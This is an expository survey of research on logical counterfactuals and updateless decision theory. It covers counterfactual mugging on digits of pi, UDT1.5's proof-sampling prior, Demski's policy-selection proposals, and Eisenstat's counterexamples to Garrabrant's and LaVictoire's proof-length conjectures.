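Benja Fallenstein and Christiano had already built a probability distribution over consistent theories. Their process starts with no axioms and goes through all the sentences of the language in turn. If the current theory T proves neither a sentence A nor its negation ¬A, the process adds one of the two at random as a new axiom. Otherwise T stays the same. Every consistent theory with finitely many axioms has a positive probability of arising this way. Theories like PA, which have infinitely many axioms, need a variant of the process that Slepnev left to the reader.

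This distribution does not help in the mugging, because the process never combines PA with the wrong parity. The workshop participants therefore weakened the test to require only local consistency, meaning the theory has no short proof of a contradiction. PA with the wrong parity can pass this test, because refuting the parity takes a long calculation.

The weaker test can leave the process with no way to continue. Suppose "short" means at most 1,000 lines, and that T + A and T + ¬A each have a 900-line proof of a contradiction. The first proof shows that T proves ¬A, and the second shows that T proves A. Together they give a contradiction in T alone, but it takes about 1,800 lines, so T passes the test while both extensions fail. This cannot happen under the original test, because a contradiction of any length would already have ruled out T. The participants considered adjusting the probabilities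 retroactively, but abandoned the idea because they saw no way to guarantee that the probability of each sentence would settle rather than oscillate.

### Scoring complete theories

The participants next proposed scoring theories that already exist. A complete theory contains, for every sentence, either that sentence or its negation. It may be inconsistent, and one can test it against many small constraints. For example, a theory that contains P and "if P then Q" should also contain Q. They put a probability distribution over such constraints and defined the "quality" of a theory as the probability that it satisfies a constraint drawn from that distribution. Consistent theories have quality 1. The quality of a sentence is the highest quality of any complete theory that contains it.

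Omega needs to know what the agent would do if the digit were different. The participants proposed that A counterfactually implies B if "A and B" has the same quality as A. Intuitively, this means that the most nearly consistent theory containing A also contains B.

The definition fails even for consistent theories. If PA is sound, then PA, PA with Con(PA), and PA with the negation of Con(PA) are all consistent. All three have quality 1, so PA counterfactually implies both Con(PA) and its negation. The same happens with every sentence that PA neither proves nor refutes, because several theories can tie for the highest quality and a conclusion counts as implied if any one of them contains it. With a tie in the mugging, Omega could conclude both that the agent would pay and that it would refuse.

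### Sampling random proofs

The participants then turned from whole theories to individual proofs. A spurious proof usually has to simulate the agent to show that the agent does not take an action. A natural proof derives the action's utility from the universe program, so it should often be shorter. A comment on *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* had already suggested that when two conflicting conclusions follow from the same false statement, Omega should believe the one with the shorter proof.

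To get probabilities from this idea, one can give each proof a weight that falls with its length L, such as 2^−L. The weight cannot itself be the probability of the conclusion, because in a complicated universe all the relevant proofs may be long and all their weights tiny. Only the comparison between rival conclusions matters. If the conclusions U() = 1, U() = 2 and so on have proofs of lengths L₁, L₂ and so on, the probability of U() = 1 is

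2^−L₁ / (2^−L₁ + 2^−L₂ + …)

Slepnev and Christiano found a sampling procedure that produces probabilities of this form. It generates random candidate proofs in PA, with shorter ones more likely, and discards the invalid ones. A proof of "X implies Y" counts as an arrow from X to Y. P(U()=u | A()=a) is the probability that a random arrow ends at U() = u, given that it starts at A() = a and ends at a statement of U()'s value.

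For each action, these probabilities add up to 1. If PA is sound, the action the agent actually takes leads to its true utility with probability 1. Slepnev compared the procedure to how people lower their confidence in an unproved statement when the obvious proofs fail.

The procedure also works in an inconsistent theory. Such a theory proves that an action has every utility, but the proofs differ in length, so the utilities get different probabilities. A logical prior can then combine the arrows from many theories, consistent or not, according to the theories' weights. The agent can estimate the result to any precision by sampling finitely many proofs.

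### UDT1.5

An agent that used these probabilities to choose an action would still fail on the plain bet. If it gave "even" and "odd" equal weight, it would compare accepting with declining but never consider calculating the digit first, because calculating is not one of the actions. Slepnev borrowed a solution from Wei Dai's proposed UDT2, in which the agent chooses which program to run next instead of which value to return. He called the combined algorithm UDT1.5 instead of giving it a whole version number because it might turn out to be wrong.

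The makers supply the universe program U() and a list of theories T₁, T₂, … with weights w₁, w₂, … that add up to 1. The agent A then proceeds as follows:

1. It considers a candidate program B.
2. It picks a theory at random according to the weights, samples a random valid proof in that theory, and repeats this many times.
3. It keeps only the proofs that conclude "if A runs B, then U() = u" for some u.
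4. It takes the share of these proofs that name a particular u as its estimate of P(U()=u | A runs B).
5. It multiplies each u by its probability and adds the results to get the expected utility of B.
6. After doing this for the other candidates, it runs the program with approximately the highest expected utility and returns whatever that program returns.

In symbols, let qᵢ(B, u) be the probability that a random valid proof in Tᵢ concludes "if A runs B, then U() = u". Then

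P(U()=u | A runs B) = Σᵢ wᵢ qᵢ(B, u) / Σᵢ Σᵥ wᵢ qᵢ(B, v)

where v runs over all the utilities that the theories assign to B.

If the agent receives observations, it passes them to B, so choosing B fixes a whole mapping from observations to actions, as in UDT1.1. When PA is the only theory on the list, Slepnev expected the agent to give the same answers as earlier versions of UDT.

When the agent chooses a program B, it judges B using only what the makers knew about mathematics, but B can do any calculation once it runs.

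### An invented example

Suppose the list contains only PA plus "even" and PA plus "odd", each with weight 1/2. Suppose also that the natural proofs all have the same length and that the agent can neglect all other proofs. These illustrative assumptions are not from Slepnev's post.

For the mugging, the expected utilities are:

| Program B | Utility in PA plus "even" | Utility in PA plus "odd" | Expected utility |
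|---|---|---|---|
| Always pay | −$100 | $10,000 | $4,950 |
| Always refuse | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The agent runs the program that pays. It pays the $100 even if it could verify within seconds that the digit is even, because the program doesn't check the digit.

Now suppose someone offers a bet that wins $1 if the digit is odd and loses $1 if it is even:

| Program B | Utility in PA plus "even" | Utility in PA plus "odd" | Expected utility |
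|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | −$1 | $1 | $0 |
| Decline | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Calculate, and accept only if the digit is odd | $0 | $1 | $0.50 |

The entries for the calculating program have short proofs, because a proof can use the added axiom in place of the calculation. In PA plus "even", for example, the axiom gives the parity, so the program declines. When the agent runs the program, it finds the real digit by ordinary calculation, so it either wins $1 or declines.

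The mugging table leaves out the calculating program because its value depends on how Omega makes its prediction, which Nesov and his critics disagreed about in 2009. The program is worth $5,000 if the simulated agent finds the real digit and nothing if it finds the supposed one. UDT1.5 can handle either kind of U(), but it doesn't determine which one describes Omega.

### How much proof length can do

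One of the two theories also contains proofs that use its contradiction. Suppose the digit is really odd. In PA plus "even", a proof can calculate the digit, contradict the axiom, and conclude that always paying yields any utility at all. Say the natural proof has length 100 and the misleading one has length 120, although a proof that really calculated the billionth digit would be far longer. The ratio of their weights is

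2^−100 / 2^−120 = 2^20 = 1,048,576

so the natural proof outweighs the misleading one by about a million to one. That figure compares just two proofs. The probability of a conclusion depends on the weights of all its proofs, including those padded with unnecessary lines.

A one-in-a-million probability is harmless only if the stakes are limited. If the misleading proof concludes that U() = $10,000, it changes the expected utility by about a cent, but if it concludes that U() = $1 billion, it adds about $954. Writing a number large enough to outweigh every natural conclusion takes only a few more symbols. The makers can prevent this by counting only utilities within a fixed range.

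Proof lengths can also override the weights of the theories. UDT1.5 pools the proofs from all the theories before it selects the relevant ones, so a theory with shorter proofs contributes more of them. Suppose PA plus "even" and PA plus "odd" start with equal weights, but the natural proof about the paying program has length 100 in the first and 120 in the second. Almost all the relevant proofs then come from PA plus "even", so paying appears to lose almost $100, and the agent refuses. If the lengths are reversed, paying appears to earn almost $10,000. The agent could avoid this by calculating the probabilities within each theory before averaging them, although a consistent theory on the list might prove nothing about some program.

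All this assumes that natural proofs are shorter than misleading ones. A reader of *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* asked what happens if the proof of the digit's parity is shorter than any proof that the agent would pay. Assuming the false parity then gives short proofs both that the agent pays and that it refuses, and the reader saw no reason to penalize the agent for that. Another commenter replied that a logical coin may have to be harder to settle than simple facts about the agent. If the coin were as obvious as 1 = 1, the agent's earlier self would have known the result and would not have committed to paying.

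That answer covers very easy coins, but not a complicated agent facing a coin that its makers couldn't compute and that is still easier to settle than the agent's behavior. Later counterexamples show that the natural proof is not always the shorter one.

### Choosing the prior

Slepnev claimed success for UDT1.5 only "given a suitable prior", and the equal weights in the example were an assumption. In his 2012 post he suggested that a logical prior would encode its creator's arbitrary "logical degrees of caring", much as an ordinary prior over universes encodes how much the creator cares about each one. One reader called this a type error, arguing that sentences describe mathematical structures and that an agent should care about the structures, not the descriptions. But an inconsistent theory describes no structure, so a prior over structures would leave out the theory that the agent needs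 in the mugging.

Giving every sentence a probability of 1/2 would not work either, because the agent must at least know that a program that always pays will pay. Abram Demski made this point in *Naturalistic Logical Updates*, which replaces the prior in UDT1.5 but keeps the search for a program. He wanted a prior under which a proof is good evidence no matter who finds it. An agent should respond the same way to a theorem proved on someone else's computer as to one proved on its own, provided it knows that both run the same theorem-prover.

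Demski's prior comes from a process much like the one the workshop abandoned. It draws random sentences and accepts each one that is consistent with those already accepted. The consistency check depends only on how the sentences are built from "and", "or", "not" and "PA proves that". The process can accept "The digit is even" when it is false, because the check does not calculate digits.

An algorithm can always carry out this check. The process never gets stuck, because if the accepted sentences ruled out both A and ¬A, they would already have failed the check, and the process would not have accepted them all. The check also uses the principle that whatever PA proves is true. A random theory that contains "PA proves that the digit is odd" therefore cannot contain "the digit is not odd", and conditioning on the proof's existence raises the probability of "odd" to 1.

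One of UDT1.5's authors replied that he was not attached to the earlier prior and welcomed work on a better one. Demski had not shown that the new prior's probabilities become coherent as the agent proves more theorems. He also wanted a statement's probability to fall after a long, unsuccessful search for a proof, but the construction does not guarantee this.

Benson-Tilsen, in *Open problem*, treats the conflict between an agent's earlier and later selves as a change of goals. Before it knows the digit, the agent gives up some utility in the "even" world for the sake of the "odd" world. Once it learns that the digit is even, it stops giving any weight to the other world. Benson-Tilsen asks for a "thin" logical prior that meets three demands:

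- The prior takes in no new logical facts when the agent computes it more precisely.
- It knows what the available policies would lead to.
- It allows a policy to use the results of later calculations.

These demands are in tension, because the agent learns logical facts by calculating what a policy leads to. He contrasts a thin prior with a "small" one, a finite state of belief that the agent computes once and then uses to decide which computation to run next. He attributes something like this idea to Christiano. A small prior is probably stable, but only trivially, since all one can say about the agent is that it does whatever looked best at one moment. Much the same is true of UDT1.5 once it has handed control to B.

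Benson-Tilsen thinks the prior may contain some logical facts from the start. The agent will refuse muggings based on those facts, but this causes no instability, because every earlier version of the agent knew them too. He adds that what makes a prior good may depend partly on human judgment, in which case we could not identify the right one by mathematics alone.

### Averaging over a sequence of problems

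In *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (2017), Garrabrant described two problems for agents that use logical inductors, which are algorithms that use a simulated market to assign probabilities to mathematical statements and improve those probabilities over time. One problem is that such an agent never observes the results of actions it does not take. The other is that nobody knew how to make the agent updateless about logic. In *An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions* (2017), Demski asked whether solving the first problem would also solve the second.

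Demski assumes that the agent has a trustworthy hypothetical axiom system, in which it can suppose that it followed a different strategy and prove what utility it would have got. This settles the five-and-ten problem by assumption, because the agent accepts the result if the system proves that taking ten would have been worse. Demski does not construct such a system. Even with one, the agent still refuses to pay in a single mugging, because paying would not turn an even digit into an odd one.

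The agent can instead consider a sequence of muggings on consecutive digits of pi. If half the digits are even in the long run, always paying averages $4,950 per problem and always refusing averages nothing. Demski's procedure, average decision theory, starts with a finite list of strategies and a small number ε. Before each new problem, the agent does the following:

1. It notes which strategy it used last.
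2. For every strategy on the list, it uses the hypothetical system to find the average utility that the strategy would have earned on the problems so far.
3. If another strategy's average is higher than its own strategy's by more than ε, it switches to the one with the best average. Otherwise it keeps its strategy.

Demski proved that under two conditions, the agent's long-run average payoff comes within ε of that of the best strategy on the list. First, each strategy's average must approach a limit. Second, two strategies that agree from some point onward must have the same long-run average, so early mistakes don't affect it. Once the averages have nearly settled, no other strategy's average can rise more than ε above that of the agent's current strategy, and the agent stops switching. It then earns the same long-run average as the strategy it has kept. If an early choice affects the payoffs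 forever, the guarantee fails, and the agent ignores that effect when it chooses.

The result depends on which sequence the problem belongs to. If the sequence includes only even digits, paying loses an average of $100 and the agent learns to refuse, although each mugging looks the same as before. Demski observed that the sequence acts much like a prior, because it determines which possibilities the agent prepares for. He suggested choosing the broader sequence when there is no reason to do otherwise, but did not expect to find a universal one. In the discussion, he described the method as pretending not to know which problem in the sequence one is facing.

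### How long to reason before fixing a policy

Demski's next proposal, in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (December 2017), is an agent that runs a logical inductor for a short time and uses its early prices to choose a policy. The agent then runs the inductor for longer, and the policy determines how it uses the later prices. If the later stage is n, the earlier one is f(n), where f grows more slowly than n. This proposal needs neither a sequence of muggings nor a list of inconsistent theories.

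For large enough n, the agent pays in the mugging if the coin is too hard to compute by stage f(n). If f grows more slowly, the agent also pays when the coin is easier to compute, but it takes longer to arrive at reasonable policies because it chooses them with cruder beliefs. The ideal stage comes after the beliefs become sensible but before the agent learns the coin's outcome. Demski called the method "a dirty trick" because it gives no guidance on choosing f. One reader suggested using an even earlier stage, f(f(n)), to decide how to use stage f(n), but this still requires choosing f.

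The same reader warned that an overly updateless agent may hand control to parties that its makers do not believe exist. But an agent that updates too readily may miss chances to cooperate.

*Two Types of Updatelessness* (2018), also by Demski, shows why there is no obvious stopping point. Suppose the coin is whether a large pseudorandom number is prime. An agent that knows nothing about primes cannot judge the bet sensibly, while one that runs a full test knows the answer. There are many partial tests between these extremes. Learning that the number is odd roughly doubles the probability that it is prime, and checking whether it is divisible by 3 changes the probability again. The problem does not determine how many of these tests the agent should apply before it fixes its policy.

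Some problems do not require such a precise choice. In a version of Newcomb's problem called Agent Simulates Predictor, the agent can compute what the predictor did. If it then treats the contents of the boxes as settled, it takes both. The predictor can foresee this, so it leaves the closed box empty. An agent that commits to taking only the closed box gets the million itself, so committing is better under any reasonable prior. Demski calls these "all-upside" cases. Counterfactual mugging is a "mixed-upside" case, because the agent pays for a gain that goes to a version of itself it no longer believes is real, and the size of that gain depends on the prior. He suggested handling the two kinds of case separately, with strong guarantees for the all-upside ones and a looser compromise for the rest.

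A commenter on that post analyzed the mugging with proofs of three lengths. The agent searches only short proofs, the predictor searches medium ones, which are long enough to simulate the agent, and only a long proof can determine the coin's outcome. The agent easily proves that paying is worth −$100 on one side of the coin and $10,000 on the other, a total of $9,900. Refusing could be worth more only if the predictor could prove that the agent pays when asked. But the predictor can also prove that a refusing agent refuses. Together, these two proofs would determine the coin's outcome at medium length, which is impossible, so the agent pays.

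The agent reaches this result without being able to work out the consequences of refusing. If the coin had a medium proof, the predictor could use it to prove that any agent would have paid in the case that did not occur, and would reward them all. To rule this out, the agent would have to prove that the coin is hard. The commenter argued that an agent too weak to compute the coin is also too weak to prove this. The reply was that experience or cryptographic assumptions might make a logical inductor confident that the coin is hard. The commenter accepted that this might work and proposed that the agent spend a small, fixed amount of time choosing a successor program and then run it. This is close to UDT1.5, with a short period of thought in place of the makers' list of theories.

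Martín Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024) argues that no rule independent of an agent's beliefs can determine when its actions should depend on what it learns later. Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that an updateless agent can still learn anything and then respond as its earlier self would have wanted. Soto agreed, but pointed out that the earlier self has to decide which responses it wants before it has done much thinking, and agents with different priors will decide differently.

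One reader of *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* proposed that an agent should update on the results of computations but stay updateless about observations. Such an agent would refuse to pay in the mugging on a digit of pi once it had calculated the digit. The reader accepted that loss so that the agent would never have a reason to avoid clear thinking, and added that an agent expecting such muggings could build another agent that would pay. Soto answered that the line between computation and observation may not be sharp. Other agents might also gain by staying updateless about logic, and an agent that builds a successor to deal with them must choose its commitments before it has thought much about their consequences.

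## Using proof length to say what holds in an impossible world

UDT1.5 uses proof lengths as weights in an average, so its agent never has to determine what would be true if a digit of pi were different. In the mugging, Omega does have to determine this before it can reward anyone. Suppose the trillionth digit of pi is in fact even. A comment under *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* proposes that the agent takes action a in the world where the digit is odd if PA plus "the digit is odd" has a short proof that the agent takes a, and this proof is much shorter than PA's shortest proof that the digit is even.

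The enlarged theory is inconsistent, so it also proves that the agent takes every other action. Those proofs are long because they must first establish the digit's real parity.

Two rival actions cannot both qualify. Suppose PA needs at least 1,000,000 symbols to prove that the digit is even, and the enlarged theory had 1,000-symbol proofs both that the agent pays and that it refuses. A program returns only one action, so the two proofs together would derive a contradiction from "the digit is odd" in little more than 2,000 symbols. PA could then prove that the digit is even in far fewer than 1,000,000 symbols, contrary to the assumption. There may also be no action that qualifies, for instance because the agent's program is harder to analyze than the digit.

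The supposition also affects every calculator. If a program computes the trillionth digit by a standard formula, PA can prove that the program is correct without running it, and this proof does not depend on what the digit is. PA with the added axiom then has a short proof that the program shows an odd digit, whether the program runs on someone's desk or as a subroutine of the agent.

This definition therefore supports Nesov's side of the 2009 dispute. A simulated agent that calculates the digit gets the digit supposed in the counterfactual, so an agent gains nothing in the mugging by calculating first. The encrypted calculations in Appel's objection may be an exception. If PA has no short proof that an obscure program computes pi, the theory has no short proof that the program outputs the supposed digit.

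The commenter called the definition approximate and said it breaks down in edge cases. It was motivated by more than logical coins, because an agent that knows its own program probably needs the same construction to compare ordinary actions. Another reader found no standard way to build such counterfactual scenarios, and thought the right choice in the mugging depended entirely on how the test was specified.

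### Garrabrant's conjecture

In May 2015, at a MIRI workshop on decision theory, Scott Garrabrant proposed a more general claim. For any two sentences φ and ψ, if the shortest proof of φ → ψ is much shorter than the shortest proof of φ → ¬ψ, then ψ is a legitimate counterfactual consequence of φ. Most participants expected this to be false. After many failed attempts to find a counterexample, they began to call it the "Trolljecture".

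Garrabrant deliberately left three of the conjecture's terms informal. One of them, "legitimate counterfactual consequence", has no definition, so he could only give examples. A good definition would solve many of the field's open problems. One example uses 3SAT, a logic puzzle that is as hard as any problem whose solutions computers can check quickly. "P equals NP" is a legitimate consequence of "computers can solve 3SAT quickly", whether or not P does equal NP. In Newcomb's problem, "the box is empty" is a legitimate consequence of "I take both boxes", even for someone who takes only one. A causal decision theorist would reject the Newcomb example, so the intuitions behind the conjecture already favor theories like UDT.

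"Much shorter" could mean shorter by a margin that some computable function sets. But then a single pair of sentences could never refute the conjecture, because its defenders could always choose a function that gives a larger margin. Garrabrant suggested reading the phrase as "half as long" until someone found a counterexample.

He also did not say which formal system the proofs should use. He wanted to exclude cases where people reject ψ as a consequence of φ because a system stronger than PA proves φ → ¬ψ very quickly, even though PA cannot prove it.

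The conjecture gives only a sufficient condition. One reader used the false equation 52 × 63 = 3126 (the product is 3276) to show why the condition could not also be necessary. If the equation were true, 51 × 63 would seem to be 63 less, or 3063. But the equation does not seem to imply that some map needs five colors, contrary to the four-color theorem. Simple multiplication refutes the equation in a few steps, so explosion gives short proofs of both conclusions and of their negations. The proofs do not differ much in length, yet only the conclusion about 51 × 63 seems legitimate.

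### Eisenstat's counterexample

Sam Eisenstat soon found a counterexample, and *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* gives a simplified version with two short programs. The universe U() works as follows:

- If A() = 1 and PA is consistent, it returns 10.
- If A() = 1 and PA is inconsistent, it returns 0.
- If A() takes any other action, it returns 5.

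The agent A() can find out whether PA proves a given sentence. It returns 1 if PA proves A() = 1 → U() = 10, and otherwise it returns 2. Action 2 yields 5, so the agent only has to check whether action 1 yields more.

PA is consistent, as nearly all mathematicians believe, so action 1 would seem to yield 10. But PA proves that it yields 0:

1. Suppose A() = 1. The agent returns 1 only if PA proves A() = 1 → U() = 10, so PA does prove this conditional.
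2. PA can also prove that it proves the conditional, and hence that the agent's search succeeds. PA therefore proves A() = 1.
3. From the conditional and A() = 1, PA proves U() = 10.
4. U() returns 10 only if PA is consistent, so PA proves Con(PA).
5. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA is inconsistent.
6. Since A() = 1 and PA is inconsistent, U() = 0.

PA can carry out all of this reasoning, including the proof of Gödel's theorem, so it proves A() = 1 → U() = 0. If it also proved A() = 1 → U() = 10, the agent would take action 1 and U() would have to return both 0 and 10. So if PA is sound, it does not prove the second conditional, and the agent takes action 2 and gets 5.

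The conjecture applies only if the opposite conditional, A() = 1 → U() ≠ 0, has no proof of similar length. It has no proof in PA of any length. Because PA cannot prove Con(PA), it has models in which PA is inconsistent. In such a model, PA "proves" every sentence, including the one the agent is looking for, so the agent takes action 1 and U() returns 0. The opposite conditional is false in that model, so PA cannot prove it, because PA proves only what is true in all its models.

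The conjecture therefore implies that if the agent had taken action 1, it would have received 0 and PA would have been inconsistent. Eisenstat found both conclusions intuitively wrong. Someone unsure of the outcome might divide their belief between 0 and 10, but it would still be surprising if a correct account of counterfactuals gave 0 with certainty.

The mistake is in line 1. The agent takes action 1 because the proof search succeeds, and the argument reasons backwards from the action to that cause. This is valid logic, but it isn't what people mean when they ask what would happen if the agent took action 1. Someone who pushes a barometer's needle to "storm" does not expect a storm. In Pearl's theory, setting a variable removes the equation that normally determines it, so the change affects only what the variable causes. Eisenstat concluded that logic did not yet have a good analogue of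 this operation.

Eisenstat had also considered a defense of PA's answer. Counterfactuals might depend on a state of knowledge, and PA cannot prove its own consistency, so an agent that reasons in PA might regard PA's consistency as something it controls. He doubted this. Ignorance would explain why PA left the consequences of action 1 undecided, but PA instead proves that the action and PA's inconsistency go together. One reader suggested that the agent could be reasoning coherently that freely choosing the action would make arithmetic inconsistent, but mostly did not believe it.

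A defender of the conjecture could object that a proof that does not exist has no length to compare. Eisenstat's answer was to limit the agent's search to proofs of length at most n. The derivation of A() = 1 → U() = 0 still works, and its length grows only in proportion to the logarithm of n. PA can now also prove A() = 1 → U() = 10, by running the agent's full search and showing that the agent does not take action 1. But any such proof must be longer than n, because the agent would have found a shorter one and taken the action. The ratio of the second proof's length to the first's therefore grows without bound as n increases.

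### Fallenstein's related example

Benja Fallenstein had already found a similar problem, the universe described earlier in which taking ten pays 10 unless PA proves that the agent does not take ten. For an agent that uses the chicken rule, PA proves that taking ten pays 0 and does not prove that it pays 10, so the conjecture implies that taking ten would have paid 0.

Fallenstein considered whether this failure mattered, given that every agent fails on some problem. For any agent A′, one can build an "evil" problem that punishes whoever takes the same action as A′ and rewards whoever takes the other action. A′ always loses, even though a trivial program would win. Fallenstein did not count this against A′, because A′ would still have lost if it had chosen differently. Provable conditionals give the same answer, so they agree with intuition about evil problems.

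Failure is also excusable when the agent can tell that it lacks the information it needs to choose well. For example, suppose a universe rewards action 1 if PA is consistent and action 2 if it is not. PA then proves nothing useful about either action.

Fallenstein's universe contains no such warning, and an outside observer who judged the agent by the same conditionals would conclude that it had chosen optimally. A stronger formal system would give the right answer here, but one can build a similar universe in which that system also gives the wrong answer.

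### A score based on two proof lengths

At a later MIRI workshop, Patrick LaVictoire discussed a related approach with Jonathan Lee and Holger Dell, and then proposed a revised conjecture. He suggested assuming that the agent takes the action, in a theory that also contains the true axioms relevant to the problem, even if this makes the theory inconsistent.

In Eisenstat's example, PA proves that the agent takes action 1 exactly when PA is inconsistent. Supposing A() = 1 therefore means supposing the negation of Con(PA), which PA cannot refute, so PA plus A() = 1 is consistent. This theory proves U() = 0, which is the wrong answer. Adding Con(PA) makes the theory inconsistent, so it proves both U() = 0 and U() = 10. The proof of U() = 10 is very short, because the code of U() returns 10 when A() = 1 and PA is consistent, and both of these are now axioms. The proof of U() = 0 has to include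 a proof of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, so the shortest relevant proof gives the right answer, U() = 10.

LaVictoire thought the same reasoning handled Fallenstein's example. If PA proved that the agent does not take ten, it would also prove that the chicken rule makes the agent take ten, so PA would be inconsistent. With Con(PA) as an axiom, one can therefore show in only a few steps that PA has no such proof and that taking ten yields 10.

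To make the comparison exact, LaVictoire defined the proof distance d_S(φ) as the length of the shortest proof of φ from a set of axioms S, or infinity if there is no proof. The proof-length score of φ is

ν_S(φ) = d_S(¬φ) / (d_S(¬φ) + d_S(φ))

He called the score a valuation and read it as the "probability" that φ holds under the supposition S. If S is consistent, every theorem has a score of 1 and every refutable sentence has a score of 0. A sentence that S neither proves nor refutes has no score, though one can assign it 1/2 by taking a limit over searches of increasing length.

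The interesting case is an inconsistent S, where every sentence has a finite distance. As an invented example, suppose the shortest contradiction in S takes 1,000,000 symbols and the shortest proof of φ takes 1,000. A proof of ¬φ needs at least about 999,000 symbols, because together with the proof of φ it would give a contradiction. It needs at most slightly more than 1,000,000, because one can always derive the contradiction and then use explosion. The score of φ therefore lies between about

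999,000 / (999,000 + 1,000) = 0.999

and

1,000,000 / (1,000,000 + 1,000) ≈ 0.999

A sentence that can be proved or refuted only by explosion has a distance of about 1,000,000 on both sides and a score of about 1/2.

The revised conjecture concerns agents and universes that can be written as formulas of provability logic. It uses a sequence of theories that starts with PA, where each later theory adds the statement that the previous one is consistent. LaVictoire conjectured that if one goes far enough along this sequence and adds A() = a, the utility with a high score is the correct answer to "what if the agent took a?" He was not very confident in this, and he limited it to an outside observer's judgments about an agent. He made no claim about an agent that chose its own actions by such scores.

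A reader asked how the score would handle Agent Simulates Predictor, the version of Newcomb's problem where the agent can compute what the predictor did. In this version, the agent gets the million only if there is a short enough proof that it takes just the closed box. One tentative answer was that "it gets the million" and "it gets nothing" would both score about 1/2, supposing the agent takes only the closed box. The agent would then have no reason from the score to leave the second box behind.

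### How the scores differ from probabilities

Let N be the number of lines in the shortest proof of a contradiction from S. Every sentence then has a proof of at most N + 1 lines, since explosion takes one more line under LaVictoire's convention, and every proof has at least one line. It follows that

1/(N + 2) ≤ ν_S(φ) ≤ (N + 1)/(N + 2)

If N is 10, no score is below 1/12 or above 11/12. If N is 1,000,000, scores can come within about a millionth of 0 or 1.

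LaVictoire thought this might be an advantage. A mathematician can reason fairly confidently about what would follow if Fermat's Last Theorem were false, because its proof is very long, but would find it much harder to say anything about mathematics in a world where 1 + 1 = 3. He acknowledged that naive set theory does not fit this pattern, because Russell's contradiction has a short proof, yet mathematicians reasoned mostly coherently before they noticed it.

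Comments on the proposal include a proof that two different utilities cannot both score much above 2/3 under the same action, if there is a short proof that the two numbers differ. One can lower the limit to about 1/2. U() returns only one number, so adding a few lines to a proof of U() = 10 gives a refutation of U() = 0, and vice versa. If one utility has a much shorter proof than the other, it gets a high score and the other gets a low one.

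With three or more utilities, the scores may add up to more than 1. Suppose the theory proves U() = 0, U() = 5 and U() = 10, each in about N/2 lines, and has no shorter way to refute any of them. Each utility then scores 1/2, for a total of 1.5. An agent would have to rescale these scores before using them as weights in an expected utility.

The scores can also break a more basic rule of probability, which is that for any sentences φ and θ, the probabilities of "φ and θ" and "φ and not θ" must add up to the probability of φ. LaVictoire showed that the scores approximately obey this rule when φ, θ or the negation of either has a proof much shorter than N. The error is then roughly the length of that proof divided by N.

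When neither sentence has such a short proof or refutation, the rule can break down. LaVictoire considered a φ with a proof of length N/2 and a θ with a proof of length N/3, where these proofs have nothing to do with each other or with the contradiction. The distances and scores are then approximately as follows:

| Sentence | Shortest proof | Shortest refutation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| φ | N/2 | N | 2/3 |
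| φ and θ | 5N/6 | N | 6/11 |
| φ and not θ | N | at least N/3 | at least 1/4 |

The proof of "φ and θ" joins the two separate proofs, so its length is N/2 + N/3 = 5N/6. Only explosion proves "φ and not θ", and refuting it takes at least as long as proving θ. The scores for these two conjunctions add up to at least 6/11 + 1/4 ≈ 0.80, which is more than the 0.67 for φ alone. LaVictoire assumed that the proofs were independent without constructing an actual pair of sentences, and he did not know whether this mismatch in the scores could be used against his conjecture. *Counterfactual Induction*, which later built a market around proof-length scores, requires only that the value of "φ or ψ" not exceed the sum of the values of φ and ψ.

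### An unrelated fact

The revised conjecture failed too. Eisenstat found a counterexample to a stronger version of it, which assumes that PA is sound instead of only consistent. Let X be a sentence that has nothing to do with the agent, and suppose that PA with this assumption has no proof or refutation of X shorter than some length L. X might say, for example, that a very distant digit of pi is even. The agent chooses between actions a and b, and U() works as follows:

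- If A() = a and X is true, it returns 10.
- If A() = a and X is false, it returns 0.
- If A() = b, it returns 5.

The agent searches for a PA proof shorter than L that A() = a → U() = 10. It returns a if it finds one and b otherwise. Because X has no short proof, the search fails, and the agent returns b and gets 5.

An observer who wants to know what a would have paid adds A() = a to PA and the assumption that PA is sound. The resulting theory has a very short proof of U() = 10:

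1. A() = a, by the added axiom.
2. The agent takes a only if PA proves A() = a → U() = 10 in fewer than L symbols, so PA proves this conditional.
3. PA is sound, so the conditional is true.
4. U() = 10, from lines 1 and 3.

This proof works whether or not X is true. A proof of U() = 0 would refute X, because U() returns 0 only when X is false. Since X is unrelated to the agent, Eisenstat expected the shortest refutation to have a length comparable to L even in this inconsistent theory, though he offered this as an intuition, not a proof. The score of U() = 10 is then close to 1, even if X is false and taking a would have yielded 0. The theory also quickly proves X, so supposing that the agent took a would imply a particular parity for a distant digit of pi.

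One reader thought this verdict was acceptable, arguing that an agent of this kind takes action a only when a short proof exists, so if it had taken a, there would have been such a proof and X would have been true. The reader then noticed that the original conjecture had failed because of this same reasoning from an action back to the mathematics that produced it. Replacing every copy of the agent's code in U() with the action a and running the result would avoid such reasoning, but it misses programs with different code that depend on the same mathematical facts. The reader decided that a little backward reasoning was necessary to connect such programs, and kept proof length as the best available candidate.

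The reader was right that the alternative is too narrow. In the Prisoner's Dilemma against a program that computes the same function differently, an agent must infer something about that function from its own action to work out what its opponent does. But this does not make the verdict about X acceptable, because X does not describe another program that resembles the agent. The score does not distinguish an inference that connects two related programs from one that connects the agent's choice to an arbitrary fact.

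### Putting logical facts in order

If backwards reasoning is the problem, one possible fix is to put logical facts in a causal order and let a supposition change only what comes later. The simplest order puts the agent's decision first and treats everything provable from it in PA as a consequence. Eisenstat noted that this works wherever proof-based UDT works but fails on his first counterexample, because it makes the inconsistency of PA an effect of the agent's action.

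Proof length suggests another order, in which a fact with a proof of length k becomes available at time k. In a discussion of this idea, Daniel Satanove objected that it describes an agent that searches through proofs in order of length, while other agents search in a more directed way. Delaying every proof of an equation of the form a + b = c by one step would give a different order that would probably work just as well. Satanove thought the order described how an agent learns mathematics, not a property of mathematics itself.

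Eisenstat saw difficulties with both views. It seemed absurd to him that there would be a fact about whether 417 × 596 = 248,532 comes before or after 251 × 622 = 156,122. But the order cannot depend only on what the agent knows, because in a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, the agent has to consider what would happen if the contents were different from what it sees. He was pessimistic about the whole approach. As far as he knew, only the arrangement that puts the agent's decision first both defined a causal network over logical statements and worked on some easy examples.

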